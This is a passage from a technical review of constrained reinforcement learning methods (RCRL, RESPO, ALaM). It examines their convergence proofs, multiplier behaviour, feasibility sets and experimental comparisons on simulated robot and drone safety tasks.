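- If the policy never breaks the rule, h is zero at every step of every possible run, so every discounted sum is zero and so is their average.
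- If the average is zero, no possible run can have a positive sum, because no run has a negative sum to offset it. Every term in a sum is h multiplied by a positive discount, so h must be zero at every step.

("Possible" here means having a probability above zero. In a continuous environment, the statement holds except for a set of runs with probability zero.)

A cost budget of zero at each start state is therefore equivalent to a reachability constraint. This does not hold for the usual CMDP, where the budget is positive or applies to an average over start states. The drawback, as with any h that is never negative, is the loss of the safety margin.

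### Returning to the feasible set

Proposition 2 addresses the objection that RCRL may stay outside the feasible set. Suppose that in a deterministic environment with no time limit, some policy can get from a state s into its own feasible set in a finite number of steps. Then for every discount factor close enough to 1, the optimal policy for RESPO's objective also enters its own feasible set from s, with the lowest possible discounted cost.

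A policy that never enters the feasible set keeps violating the constraint forever, so its discounted total of violations grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The total stays bounded for a policy that enters after a finite number of steps. Entering therefore gives a lower total at some γ below 1.

How close to 1 the discount factor must be depends on the path back to safety. For example, a robot might either stay where it is, with a violation of 1 at every step, or leave through a worse area, with a violation of 5 at each step there and none afterwards.

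| Discount γ | Steps needed to leave | Cost of staying | Cost of leaving | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 20 | 40 | Staying |
| 0.99 | 10 | 100 | 48 | Leaving |
| 0.99 | 30 | 100 | 130 | Staying |
| 0.999 | 30 | 1,000 | 148 | Leaving |

Ganai and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in their experiments, so a robot that followed their objective perfectly would still stay outside in the third row. Minimizing V_h would keep the robot outside in all four rows, because its largest violation would be 1 if it stayed outside and 5 if it went in.

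The proof also treats the longest gap between violations as a fixed, finite number. This is correct if the environment has finitely many states, because a deterministic run that never enters the feasible set must eventually repeat itself. With infinitely many states, a policy might postpone each violation longer than the last, so the proof needs another assumption to rule this out. The proposition does not cover noisy environments, where, for example, a gust can push a drone out of any region it has just entered.

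### One training step

The algorithm trains a reward critic Q, a cost critic Q_c, the policy, the REF network p and the multiplier λ. Both critics use ordinary temporal-difference targets, with h as the cost, so the safety critic is the one from a standard CMDP method. The policy update then combines the two critics:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \zeta\,\gamma^t\big[-(1-p)\,Q + (\lambda(1-p)+p)\,Q_c\big]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

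Here ζ is the step size, and p, Q and Q_c are the estimates for the state and action at step t. The last factor is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. If the expression in brackets is negative, because the action has a high estimated reward and a low estimated cost, the update raises the action's probability.

With λ = 10, the weights on reward and cost are as follows.

| p | Reward weight, 1 − p | Cost weight, λ(1 − p) + p | Cost weight divided by reward weight |
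|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no reward term |

The balance between reward and cost hardly changes until p is close to 1. At p = 0.37, the value when a violation is certain to occur 100 steps ahead, one unit of cost offsets 10.6 units of reward instead of 10. The policy therefore behaves almost as it would in a feasible state, and it turns fully to reducing harm only when the violation is near.

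The cost weight falls from 10 to 1 as p rises. The lower weight protects the actions in feasible states from the very large updates that an infeasible state can cause in RCRL. RESPO doesn't need a large multiplier at an infeasible state because it removes the reward that the multiplier would have to outweigh.

The exact gradient of the objective uses the value of p at the start of the run, but the update uses its value at the current state. The difference matters when the drone starts in an infeasible state and recovers. The objective gives reward no weight in such a run, even after the drone is safe. With the update, p falls once the drone is back in the feasible set, so the drone can resume its task.

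The REF network learns from the runs of the current policy, although the objective requires the REF of the safest policy. If the current policy crashes from a state that is in fact feasible, p rises there and reward loses weight, so the policy learns to avoid the crash. Once the crashes stop, p falls and reward regains its weight. Ideally, λ is large enough by then to keep the policy from crashing again. In an infeasible state, the crashes continue and p stays high. This correction takes time, so the REF learns more slowly than the policy but faster than λ. In the experiments, the learning rates start at 10⁻³ for the critics, 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the policy, 10⁻⁴ for the REF and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the multiplier, which is the order the convergence proof requires.

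### A single multiplier that never falls

λ has no state argument in the algorithm, and the paper's appendix confirms that it is one trainable number. In the experiments, only the RCRL baseline and the method of Ma and colleagues used multiplier networks. RCRL identifies infeasible states through its multiplier network, whose output has to grow in those states. RESPO instead uses the REF, which has a known range from 0 to 1 and a target for every step.

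The multiplier's parameter ω changes by

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega + \zeta\, Q_c\,(1-p)\,\nabla_\omega \lambda$$

The pseudocode has a minus sign, which would lower the penalty after a violation. The convergence proof has the plus sign that the Lagrange method requires. The factor 1 − p keeps states where a violation is certain from raising the penalty for all other states.

In the earlier example with starts A and B, a shared multiplier on V_h kept rising because B has no safe choice, until the policy at A gave up 6 units of return for no benefit. RESPO avoids this if p is correct, meaning 0 at A and 1 at B. B then has no effect on λ, and the policy there takes the smaller violation. At A, λ rises by 0.025 per update at the same step size. After about 160 updates it passes 4, and the penalty for the fast choice's violation of 0.5 outweighs its 2 extra units of return, so the policy switches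 to the safe choice with a return of 8. The cost at A is then zero, so λ stops changing. This also prevents the endless cycle that RCRL's separate multipliers produced at A, where the negative V_h of a safe choice pulled the multiplier back down.

But Q_c and 1 − p are never negative, apart from estimation errors, so λ can only rise. In a noisy environment where every policy sometimes breaks the rule, it keeps rising until it reaches its cap or training ends. This does no harm in states where some action has no risk. Elsewhere it makes the policy ever more cautious. If one action returns 8 with a 2% chance of a violation of size 1, and another returns 5 with a 1% chance, the policy switches to the second when λ passes about 300. Whether λ gets that high depends on its cap, its learning rate and the length of training.

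RESPO does not require the designer to choose a cost budget, which Ganai and colleagues count as an advantage. In noisy tasks, however, these other settings determine how much reward the policy gives up for a little more safety, and their effect is harder to predict than that of a budget.

### Tests on six tasks

Ganai and colleagues tested RESPO on two tasks from each of three collections of simulated environments, Safety Gym, Safety PyBullet and Safety MuJoCo:

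- In CarGoal, a car must reach a goal without entering hazardous areas or touching fragile objects.
- In PointButton, a robot must press a series of buttons while avoiding hazards, moving objects and the wrong buttons.
- In BallRun, a ball must go as fast as possible within a speed limit and between boundaries.
- In DroneCircle, a drone must fly in a circle without leaving a safety zone, with 5% random noise added to its motion.
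- In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner earns reward for distance in either direction but must not go further back than a set line. Running backwards is the easier skill to learn.
- In Reacher, a robot arm must reach a point without entering an unsafe region.

The experiments compared RESPO with eight other methods. Plain PPO ignored safety. Four had a cost budget: PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a single multiplier, and CRPO, P3O and PCPO, which use none. The other three were RCRL, a method based on a barrier condition, and the multiplier network of Ma and colleagues with its cost limit set to zero. Each method was trained five times on each task, for nine million steps.

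| Task | RESPO | RCRL | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal | Highest reward of the safe methods, moderate violations | Low reward, few violations | Less reward than RESPO, violations at the budget |
| PointButton | High reward, among the fewest violations | Slightly more reward, over three times RESPO's violations | Less reward than RESPO, violations at the budget |
| BallRun | Among the highest rewards, almost no violations | High reward, many violations | Very low reward |
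| DroneCircle | High reward, almost no violations | Low reward, few violations | Highest reward, violations near the budget |
| HalfCheetah | Highest reward of the safe methods, no violations | Many violations | Violations well below the budget |
| Reacher | Fairly high reward, second-fewest violations | Many violations | Fairly high reward, violations near the budget |

"Safe methods" here means all except plain PPO. CRPO, P3O and PCPO mostly stayed within their budgets but rarely earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian. The barrier condition did worst on HalfCheetah, where it had far too many violations to fit on the plot. Ganai and colleagues published the results as training curves, without a table of final scores.

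RESPO had the best overall balance of reward and safety, and its results were more consistent across tasks than RCRL's. These results do not show that randomness was RCRL's main difficulty. In DroneCircle, the only task with deliberately added noise, RCRL was overcautious rather than unsafe. Its many violations came in tasks such as BallRun. One possible reason is the weak training signal of V_h, and Ganai and colleagues suggest that limiting the worst violation works poorly for rules such as a speed limit.

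The setup of the competing methods could be another reason. The RESPO team ran all the baselines themselves, and some of their choices put those methods at a disadvantage. Ma and colleagues designed their method for a positive cost limit, so that a multiplier can fall when the cost is below the limit. With a limit of zero, the multipliers can only grow. RESPO's λ can only grow too, but the factor 1 − p slows it. On the Safety Gym tasks, the average multiplier in Ma and colleagues' method quickly rose to as much as nine times RESPO's, and the policies became very cautious.

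RCRL may have been at a similar disadvantage. Yu and colleagues designed it for an h that is negative in safe states, so that a safety margin lowers the multiplier, but the RESPO paper defines V_h from an h that is never negative. If the RCRL baseline used that h, its multipliers could not fall either, and its critic could not distinguish a wide margin from a narrow one.

PPO-Lagrangian allows some violations because it aims to keep cost within a positive budget, whereas RESPO aims for zero. A cost near the budget therefore means that PPO-Lagrangian worked as intended. Determining which method is safer at a given level of reward would require results for PPO-Lagrangian at several budgets.

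### Two drones and a tunnel

Ganai and colleagues built a task with several rules of differing importance, in which two drones had to fly through a narrow tunnel one at a time. The most important rule was not to hit a wall. The next was to stay more than 0.5 metres apart so that the drones didn't collide. The least important was that they should preferably stay within 0.8 metres of each other to keep radio contact.

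RESPO had a separate REF for each of the two hard rules, p₁ for the walls and p₂ for the minimum separation. Radio contact was a soft rule with an ordinary cost budget. The training objective nests the rules so that p₁ reduces the weight of everything except the walls:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) |
| Separation cost | (1 − p₁)[λ₂(1 − p₂) + p₂] |
| Wall cost | λ₁(1 − p₁) + p₁ |

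The radio term has the same weight as reward, multiplied by its own λ. Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both 10. When p₁ and p₂ are zero, the two hard rules each have a weight of 10. If the drones are certain to get too close but can still avoid the walls, reward has no weight, the separation cost has a weight of 1 and the wall cost has a weight of 10. If a wall collision is certain, only the wall cost remains. The structure of the objective sets the order of importance, so the multipliers do not have to learn it.

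With RESPO, both drones reached their goals without touching a wall. They briefly came too close while one made way for the other, and they exceeded the radio distance while one waited for the other to pass through. With PPO-Lagrangian, RCRL and the method of Ma and colleagues, the drones hit the wall. Those three methods added up all the penalties without ranking them, so the test shows the value of the nesting more than that of the REF. The evidence is a set of plotted flights, without collision rates over many attempts.

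### A test by other researchers

*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used RESPO as a baseline for a different problem, in which a system must reach a target at the lowest cost while avoiding a forbidden region. That problem cannot be written as a CMDP, so the paper applied RESPO to a substitute problem that can be. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well RESPO solves the problem it was designed for.

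## What the convergence proofs establish

Yu et al. and Ganai et al. each prove that their algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy. Both proofs require conditions that training with neural networks does not meet, which is common for such theorems. Yu et al.'s proof for RCRL also has gaps that matter in practice. The updates can cycle forever, and even if the multiplier network converges, the policy can still be unsafe in feasible states.

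### The two theorems

Theorem 5.5 in the RCRL paper states that the policies produced during training converge almost surely (with probability 1) to a locally optimal policy for the RCRL problem. A policy is locally optimal if no small change to its parameters would improve it without breaking a constraint. Theorem 2 in the RESPO paper states the same result for RESPO's problem.

| Assumption | RCRL | RESPO |
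|---|---|---|
| Environment | Finitely many states and actions, no chance | Finitely many states and actions, chance allowed |
| Runs | Bounded length, rewards and h | Bounded length, rewards and h |
| Feasibility | Some parameter setting gives V_h ≤ 0 at every feasible start | Some parameter setting gives V_c = 0 at every start where φ* = 0 |
| Smoothness | Networks vary smoothly with their parameters | Networks vary smoothly with their parameters |
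| Learning speeds, fastest first | Critics, policy, multiplier | Critics, policy, REF, multiplier |

Both proofs adapt one from *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015), which used a single multiplier to limit the risk of very high costs. The experiments in that paper show how much it can matter that convergence is only to a local optimum. In one task, a buyer had to decide when to accept a randomly changing price, and the average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes could not exceed 3. Two algorithms, both proven to converge, ended with average costs of 2.00 and 1.34. Their averages over the worst 5% of outcomes were 2.00 and 2.21, well within the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute the gap between these averages and the limit to local optima.

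A poor local optimum of this kind lowers the reward without making the policy less safe. It also would not undermine the claim that RCRL finds the largest feasible set, because Proposition 4.1 applies to any policy that satisfies every constraint, provided that the start states cover the set. That claim depends on whether training ends with V_h at most zero at every feasible start state.

### How the shared proof works

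The proof relies on *time-scale separation*, which means updating some learned parts so much more slowly than others that the faster parts can be treated as already settled. Each part has its own sequence of step sizes, which must sum to infinity so that the updates can cover any distance. The squares of the step sizes must have a finite sum so that random errors die out. The ratio of each slower part's step size to that of the next faster part must also approach zero.

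For RCRL, the step sizes at update k could be k^(−0.6) for the critics, k^(−0.8) for the policy and 1/k for the multiplier. The policy's step size is then a tenth of the critics' at update 100,000 and a hundredth at update 10 billion.

The proof takes the parts in order of speed:

1. **Critics.** The policy and multiplier change so slowly that the critics effectively evaluate a fixed policy. Their updates are contractions, so the estimates converge.
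2. **Policy.** The critics are now accurate and the multiplier is still nearly fixed. Each policy update is a small step down the slope of the Lagrangian L, plus noise that averages out. Over many steps, the parameters θ follow the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L, adjusted to keep θ within a bounded region. L falls along every such path, like the height of a ball rolling into a hollow, so the policy comes to rest at a local minimum.
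3. **REF (RESPO only).** The REF's update is also a contraction, so the network p converges to the discounted violation probability of the settled policy.
4. **Multiplier.** For each setting ξ of the multiplier's parameters, the policy has had time to reach its resting point θ*(ξ). The multiplier climbs the slope of L until it reaches a local maximum.

Training should then end at a local saddle point, where no small change to the policy or the multiplier alone improves its objective. A standard theorem of constrained optimisation implies that the policy at such a point is locally optimal.

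The first step is weaker for networks than for tables. A contraction guarantees convergence if each update can set every state's value independently, but a network's values share parameters. Chow and colleagues therefore assume that the critic's error goes to zero, and Ganai and colleagues assume networks wide enough to reach the best fit. Yu and colleagues infer the network's convergence directly from the contraction.

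### Finite actions and smooth policies

RCRL assumes a finite set of actions and a deterministic policy whose action in each state varies smoothly with the policy's parameters. Switching between actions in a finite set is a jump, so both assumptions can hold only if the action in each state stays the same whatever the parameters are. Theorem 5.5, read literally, therefore covers only policies that cannot learn.

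Allowing continuous actions does not solve the problem if the set of states remains finite. In a deterministic environment, a small change in the action then either leaves the next state the same or switches it abruptly to another. The safety value of an action depends only on h at the present state and on the next state, so its gradient with respect to the action is zero wherever it exists, and the actor would get no information about safety from it. To be usable, the theorem would have to cover continuous states as well as continuous actions, as in the drone and robot experiments, but the proof does not.

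RESPO avoids the conflict because its policy assigns probabilities to actions, and these can vary smoothly even when the set of actions is finite. Its feasibility assumption causes a different problem, because the usual random policies give every action some chance of being chosen and so cannot achieve a cost of exactly zero from a state where even one available action is unsafe.

### The discounted value in RCRL's proof

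Yu and colleagues prove that the discounted safety update is a contraction and conclude that the critic converges to the policy's true safety value. But the solution of the discounted equation can give a safe value to a state from which a violation is inevitable, so at best the theorem applies to a looser constraint.

In an environment with finitely many states this can be repaired. Suppose h is never below −m, and any violation that is going to happen reaches at least H within K steps. Each step back from the violation shrinks the discounted value's distance above −m by at most a factor of γ, so

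$$V_\gamma(s) \ge \gamma^K (H + m) - m$$

The right-hand side is positive if γ^K exceeds m/(H + m). Every doomed state then has a positive discounted value, and the discounted constraint is equivalent to the true one. With m = 0.5, H = 1 and K = 1,000, a γ of 0.999 is high enough, but the 0.99 used in RCRL's experiments is not. In a continuous environment, violations can be arbitrarily small, so there may be no positive H, and no γ below 1, that works for every state.

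### The direction of the policy update

The second step of the proof requires the policy to follow the Lagrangian's gradient downward, and neither algorithm does exactly this. RCRL's surrogate Lagrangian multiplies V_h at each starting state by that state's multiplier. If an action later in the run affects this V_h, the exact gradient uses the starting state's multiplier, whereas the algorithm uses the multiplier of the state where the action occurs.

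Suppose every run starts at P and passes through M, with λ(P) = 10 and λ(M) = 2. If the worst violation comes after M, the exact gradient weights the safety of the action at M five times as heavily as the algorithm does. RESPO's update similarly departs from its objective by using the REF at the current state.

This may be harmless in practice, but the proof depends on L falling, and an update in a different direction isn't guaranteed to lower it. Both papers would need either a Lagrangian that matches the update or another argument for why the policy converges.

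### A problem on which RCRL never settles

Even with exact critics and the right update direction, RCRL can cycle forever, as it did at start A in the earlier two-start example. The same can happen with continuous actions. Suppose each run consists of one decision, in which the controller picks a number v between −1 and 1. The safety value is V_h = v, and the return is

$$R(v) = v^2 + 3v$$

The safe choices are those with v ≤ 0, and the best is v = 0, which has a return of 0. For a given λ, the actor performs gradient ascent on R(v) − λv, whose slope is 2v + 3 − λ.

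At λ = 0 the slope is positive everywhere, so the policy moves to v = 1. This violates the constraint, so λ rises. The slope at v = 1 is 5 − λ, so the policy stays there until λ passes 5. The slope is then negative everywhere, and the policy moves to v = −1. The constraint is now satisfied with slack, so λ falls. The slope at v = −1 is 1 − λ, so the policy stays there until λ drops below 1, then returns to v = 1. λ keeps moving between 1 and 5, and the policy is unsafe whenever λ is rising.

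If the step sizes shrink as the theorem requires, each cycle takes more updates than the last, but the cycling never stops because the step sizes sum to infinity. The example meets all of RCRL's assumptions except finiteness, which any usable version of the theorem has to drop.

The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the policy's resting point θ*(ξ) is a smooth function of the multiplier. Here the resting point jumps from 1 to −1 when λ rises to 5, and back when λ falls to 1. The best safe choice, v = 0, is a resting point only at λ = 3, where it is unstable because a small step in either direction lowers the Lagrangian. The problem has no local saddle point for the algorithm to converge to.

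The updates can also converge to an unsafe policy. For example, a car heading for the middle of a wide obstacle may hit it just as hard after a small change in steering, although a large swerve would be safe. The multiplier then rises to its cap while the policy stays the same. This is a local saddle point of the problem with a capped multiplier, even though the policy violates the safety constraint from a feasible starting state.

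### What a settled multiplier network guarantees

Suppose that training does settle, with the multiplier network's parameters ξ inside the region that the proof allows them. The network's average update must then be zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[V_h^{\pi}(s)\,\nabla_\xi \lambda_\xi(s)\big] = 0$$

This gives one equation per network parameter, whereas the RCRL problem has one constraint per feasible starting state. The two match if each state has its own parameter, as in a table. Each equation then applies to a single state, and V_h must be zero wherever the multiplier has converged to a positive value.

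At the other extreme is a network that outputs the same number ξ everywhere. Its gradient is 1 at every state, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[V_h^{\pi}(s)\big] = 0$$

This is a limit on an average, the kind of constraint RCRL was supposed to replace. If half the states have a V_h of 0.5 and the other half have −0.5, the equation holds even though half the states lead to a violation.

A slightly richer network can still leave a state unsafe indefinitely. Suppose the multiplier is linear, λ(x) = ξ₀ + ξ₁x, and x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The averages of V_h and x·V_h must both be zero, and they are if V_h is −0.3 at x = ±1 and 0.6 at x = 0, which is the unsafe state.

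The proof has this gap because it applies the saddle-point theorem to the network's parameters, ξ. The theorem guarantees that the constraint holds at every state only if the multipliers can vary independently. A saddle point in ξ shows only that no small change to this network's parameters would raise the Lagrangian. Chow and colleagues did not have this problem because they had one constraint and one multiplier.

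Narasimhan and colleagues studied the effect in 2020, two years before RCRL. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, summarise their finding that a multiplier model with too few parameters effectively enforces averages of the constraints instead of each one individually. RCRL's network for the drone task had about 69,000 parameters, so it could separate states far better than a straight line could. RCRL's equations probably come close to imposing a separate constraint at each state wherever V_h varies gradually, but the theorem doesn't measure how close.

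Infeasible states weaken the guarantee further. Their V_h is always positive, so the network's parameters can converge inside their allowed region only if negative values at other states offset it. Otherwise the parameters end up on the region's boundary, where the equations need not hold.

Convergence is also weak evidence that a policy is safe when training stops. Wiedemann and colleagues trained networks to fit noisy data with a function that never decreases. They enforced the constraint at 200 points and checked it at 10,000. Of 100 runs with a plain Lagrangian method, only 2 satisfied the constraint at every checked point, compared with 73 for an augmented Lagrangian. Most of the violations were tiny, but they kept recurring after the fit had settled. This happened because the multiplier is zero wherever the constraint holds, so nothing stops the next update from breaking it. Their task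 did not involve reinforcement learning, but RCRL's multipliers work on the same principle.

### RESPO's multiplier and its cap

RESPO needs only one multiplier because its costs are never negative. If λ settles below its cap, the average of V_c(1 − p) over the visited states must be zero. No state can have a negative value to offset a positive one, so V_c must be zero at every visited state where p is below 1, which rules out violations from those states. In RCRL, an average can allow violations because negative values can offset positive ones.

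However, λ can only rise, and it will usually reach its cap. The REF network discounts distant violations, so p is below 1 at any state that still satisfies the rule, even if a violation is certain. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the only violation on a run has size 1 and comes 100 steps later. Then V_c and p are both 0.37, and the product V_c(1 − p) is 0.23. As long as some runs start in such states, λ keeps rising.

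RESPO's guarantee therefore depends on how high the cap is. The third step of the proof needs the cap to go to infinity, because only then does the settled policy approach the safest one and its REF approach φ*. For a finite cap, Ganai and colleagues derive a sufficient size:

$$\lambda > \frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^T\, H_\Delta\, P_{\min}}$$

R_max is the largest reward per step, T is the maximum length of a run, H_Δ is the smallest difference between two possible costs, and P_min is the smallest probability of reaching a particular state at a particular point in a sampled run. The formula divides the largest possible gain in return, R_max/(1 − γ), by the smallest possible reduction in expected cost, which is a difference of H_Δ on the last step with probability P_min. If λ exceeds this ratio, even the smallest improvement in safety outweighs any possible gain in return.

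With R_max and H_Δ both 1 and P_min = 0.001, the formula gives:

| γ | T | Sufficient λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 270,000 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 2.3 billion |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2.7 million |

RESPO's experiments used γ = 0.99, but the multiplier λ could not have come near the second figure. Its learning rate fell steadily from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero over nine million environment steps, and Adam changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate per update. Even with an update after every step, λ could have risen to only about 225.

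The bound is sufficient but not necessary, and RESPO's low violation counts suggest that a far smaller λ is enough in most tasks. But the theorem gives no guarantee for those smaller values. In a continuous environment the bound is infinite, because two costs can differ by an arbitrarily small amount.

Theorem 2 also does not combine with Proposition 2, the result about returning to the feasible set, because the proposition assumes that runs never end, while the theorem assumes that they end within T steps.

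### Changing the speed of the REF

Ganai and colleagues tested the order of the learning speeds by changing the REF's learning rate.

| REF learning rate | Place in the order | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | Faster than the policy | Close to zero | Generally lower |
| 10⁻³ | Faster than the policy | About half | Little change |
| 10⁻⁴ | Between the policy and the multiplier | Normal | Normal |
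| 10⁻⁵ | Slower than the multiplier | About half | Little change |
| 10⁻⁶ | Slower than the multiplier | Close to zero | Generally lower |

Their explanation for the fast REF is that it tracks the current policy instead of the safest one, so reward can lose its weight in feasible states before the policy has time to improve. With a slow REF, p takes too long to identify infeasible states, and λ grows very large in the meantime. The slowest setting behaved much like PPO-Lagrangian with a cost budget of zero, which was safe but earned almost no reward.

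The results fit the theory but are limited evidence for it, because a tenfold change in a learning rate harms many algorithms that have no convergence theorem. A stronger test would have varied the REF's learning rate within the sixfold range between the multiplier's and the policy's, or widened the gaps between all the rates while keeping their order.

### What the authors acknowledge

Yu and colleagues describe their conditions as possibly "strict and ideal" and list four differences between the theorem and their experiments:

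- The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, but the tasks are continuous. One could divide the states into a grid at the cost of accuracy, and they chose not to.
- The smoothness of neural networks in general is an open question. The proof also confines the parameters to a bounded region, for which the experiments substitute a limit on the size of each gradient.
- Training is finite, so the step sizes cannot add up to infinity. They used decreasing learning rates in the right order instead.
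- A policy without randomness may explore too little, so they trained a random one.

The second substitution is weaker than it looks, because limiting each gradient keeps every step short, but many short steps in the same direction can still move the parameters arbitrarily far. The third item does not describe all of the experiments. In RCO, the version for sensor input, the critics and the actor had the same learning rate throughout, starting at 3 × 10⁻⁴, so the learning rates did not make the critics converge before the actor.

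RESPO's learning rates were in the right order, but they all decayed to zero in proportion, so the ratios between them stayed constant instead of growing as the theorem requires.

### A different theorem for ALaM

Zhang and colleagues avoid several of these problems in their theorem for ALaM, which fits the multiplier network by regression. The theorem allows continuous states and actions. It establishes that the multipliers converge to an optimal solution and that every limit point of the policy sequence is globally optimal among policies that satisfy the constraint at every start state.

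The convergence is *weak* in the mathematical sense, meaning that the average multiplier over any fixed region of states converges, but the values at individual states may keep changing. The proof shows that no exact update moves the multiplier function farther from any optimal one, which rules out the endless cycles of the plain method.

In return, the theorem requires much more of the problem and of each update. It assumes that the return is concave and the safety values are convex, which rules out tasks such as steering around an obstacle. It also assumes that the networks can represent every function exactly. The policy must reach the exact minimum of the augmented Lagrangian before each multiplier update, so there is no time-scale separation. RCRL and RESPO did not assume convexity, so they could claim only local optima. Ma and colleagues assumed that the constrained problem and its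 Lagrangian version have the same solution, but noted that this may not hold in complex environments.

ALaM can work where its theorem does not apply. In the example with return v² + 3v, the return is convex instead of concave. With a penalty strength ρ of 5, the updates still converge:

| Update | λ before | Policy's choice v | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | −0.67 | 1.67 |
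| 3 | 1.67 | 0.44 | 3.89 |
| 4 | 3.89 | −0.30 | 2.41 |

The distance from λ = 3 shrinks by a third each time, and v approaches the best safe choice, 0. The quadratic penalty makes the unstable resting point at v = 0 stable.

The theorem does not cover ALaM's own experiments either. The cost being limited was 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, so a tiny change in steering can turn a near miss into a collision and make the total cost jump, which violates the theorem's continuity assumption. The program also did not find the exact minimum between multiplier updates, and it allowed a small cost where the theorem requires zero.

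## State-by-state constraints compared with cost budgets

### What a budget permits

Suppose a policy starts from one of ten equally likely states. From nine of them it never breaks the safety rule, and from the tenth it incurs a cost of 10. The average cost is 1, so the policy satisfies a CMDP cost budget of 1, even though it breaks the rule every time it starts from the tenth state. If the tenth state is feasible, a reachability constraint rejects this policy, because V_h is positive there and safety at the other nine states cannot offset it.

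A cost budget can lead to repeated violations from the same starting state, because the optimal policy breaks the rule wherever each unit of cost gains the most reward.

A budget also averages over time. Yu and colleagues object that a car has to keep a safe distance at every moment, and that the average cost over a whole drive can stay low despite a collision that lasts a single step. Discounting makes this worse. With γ = 0.99, a car that enters a forbidden zone after 459 steps and stays there forever, at a cost of 1 per step, has a discounted cost of 0.99, so it too meets a budget of 1.

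### Choosing the threshold

Yu and colleagues say that a suitable budget depends on engineering intuition and varies from task to task. Part of the reason is that the violation time a budget allows depends on how often the controller acts. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a budget of 25 allows 2.5 seconds of violation at ten actions a second, but 1.25 seconds at twenty.

A harder problem is that some violations are unavoidable. Suppose the tenth start in the example is infeasible, and even the safest policy incurs a cost of 10 there. The lowest possible average cost is then 1.

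| Budget | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | No policy meets it, and the multiplier λ grows without limit |
| 1 | The nine feasible starts must have no violations |
| 2 | The nine feasible starts may have an average cost of up to 1.11 |

The right budget equals the unavoidable cost, which a designer rarely knows in advance. If two starts in ten were infeasible instead of one, that cost would be 2, and no policy could meet a budget of 1. RCRL and RESPO use a threshold of zero in every task.

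### A budget of zero

If costs are never negative, a CMDP with a budget of zero imposes the same requirement as a reachability constraint at almost every starting state, even though its budget applies only to an average. The average can be zero only if almost every starting state has an expected cost of zero, because there are no negative costs to offset positive ones. ("Almost" allows for exceptions with a total probability of zero, such as a single point in a continuous range.) By Proposition 1 in the RESPO paper, a starting state with an expected cost of zero has no violations.

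If every starting state is feasible and the environment is deterministic, the state-by-state and cost-budget problems allow the same policies and rank them by the same reward. The remaining differences are in the training signal, the multiplier and the treatment of infeasible starting states.

| | CMDP with zero budget | RCRL | RESPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal at infeasible starts | None, since no policy meets the budget | Smallest worst violation | Smallest discounted total of violations |
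| Safety critic learns | V_c | V_h | V_c |
| Multiplier | One number | A network | One number, with the REF to reduce the effect of infeasible states |

A single infeasible start with nonzero probability makes a zero budget unattainable, so λ rises forever. This need not do any harm. In the earlier example with starts A and B, let the cost of each choice be its V_h if that is positive, and zero otherwise. At A, the moderate and slow choices both have zero cost, but moderate returns 8 and slow returns 2, so no multiplier makes slow the better choice. At B, slow has the lower cost, so any λ above 10 gives the right choice at both starts. The shared multiplier on V_h led to the wrong choice at A because it also rewarded the slow choice for its wider safety margin.

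In practice, the cost estimates contain errors, and the multiplier λ amplifies them when it is large. At λ = 1,000, an error of 0.01 in the estimated cost changes the objective by the same amount as 10 units of reward.

Ganai and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with a zero budget in an ablation study. It had few violations but earned almost no reward. They explain that λ grew too large too quickly and overshadowed the reward. RESPO also requires V_c to be zero and uses a single multiplier, so the two methods differ mainly in the REF. This is good evidence that the REF matters in training, even where the two constraints are equivalent in theory.

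In a second variant, Ganai and colleagues kept the REF but used RCRL's objective, with V_h in place of V_c. This variant earned fairly high rewards but had very high costs. They attribute the high costs to V_h's weak training signal and its failure to bring the system back to the feasible set.

The second result is weaker evidence against RCRL than it looks. The plots show total cost, which RESPO is designed to minimize, but not the worst violation, which V_h measures. The policies also chose their actions partly at random, which makes the recursion for V_h inexact. Ganai and colleagues describe V_h as the variant's only difference from RESPO, so the comparison does not test separate multipliers for each state. They also did not test budgets slightly above zero, which would have shown how much reward a little tolerance recovers.

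### Turning a budget into a state constraint

A budget can also become a state constraint. In Remark 3.7 of the RCRL paper, Yu and colleagues let η(s) be the amount of budget left at state s, and define

$$h(s) = -\eta(s)$$

A state violates the constraint if the system has overspent its budget, and V_h is the largest overspend along the trajectory. If costs are never negative, the remaining budget η never rises, so V_h equals the total cost minus the starting budget.

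Suppose a drone uses 1 unit of charge per second in the air and none on its landing pad, and it must not run out while flying. If the pad is 25 seconds away and 30 units are left, the drone can land with 5 units to spare, so V_h* is −5. It can keep working at that distance for 5 more seconds before it has to turn back.

The state has to include the remaining budget. If two drones are in the same place, one may have enough budget to get home while the other, with only 20 units left, does not. A policy given only the position would treat them alike.

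The new constraint is also stricter than a CMDP's budget, because it applies to every run separately. In the opening example, a run from the tenth start would begin with a budget of 1 and exceed it by 9. If every run stays within its budget, so does the average, but the reverse does not hold.

Yu and colleagues present the idea but do not test it, and RCRL's discounted critic would handle it badly. Suppose a drone has 100 units of charge, its policy needs 105, and its controller acts once a second. The true V_h is +5, but the discounted value at γ = 0.99 is about −35. The drone appears to have a third of its charge to spare, but it will run out in the air. Discounting causes this error, as it did for the braking car.

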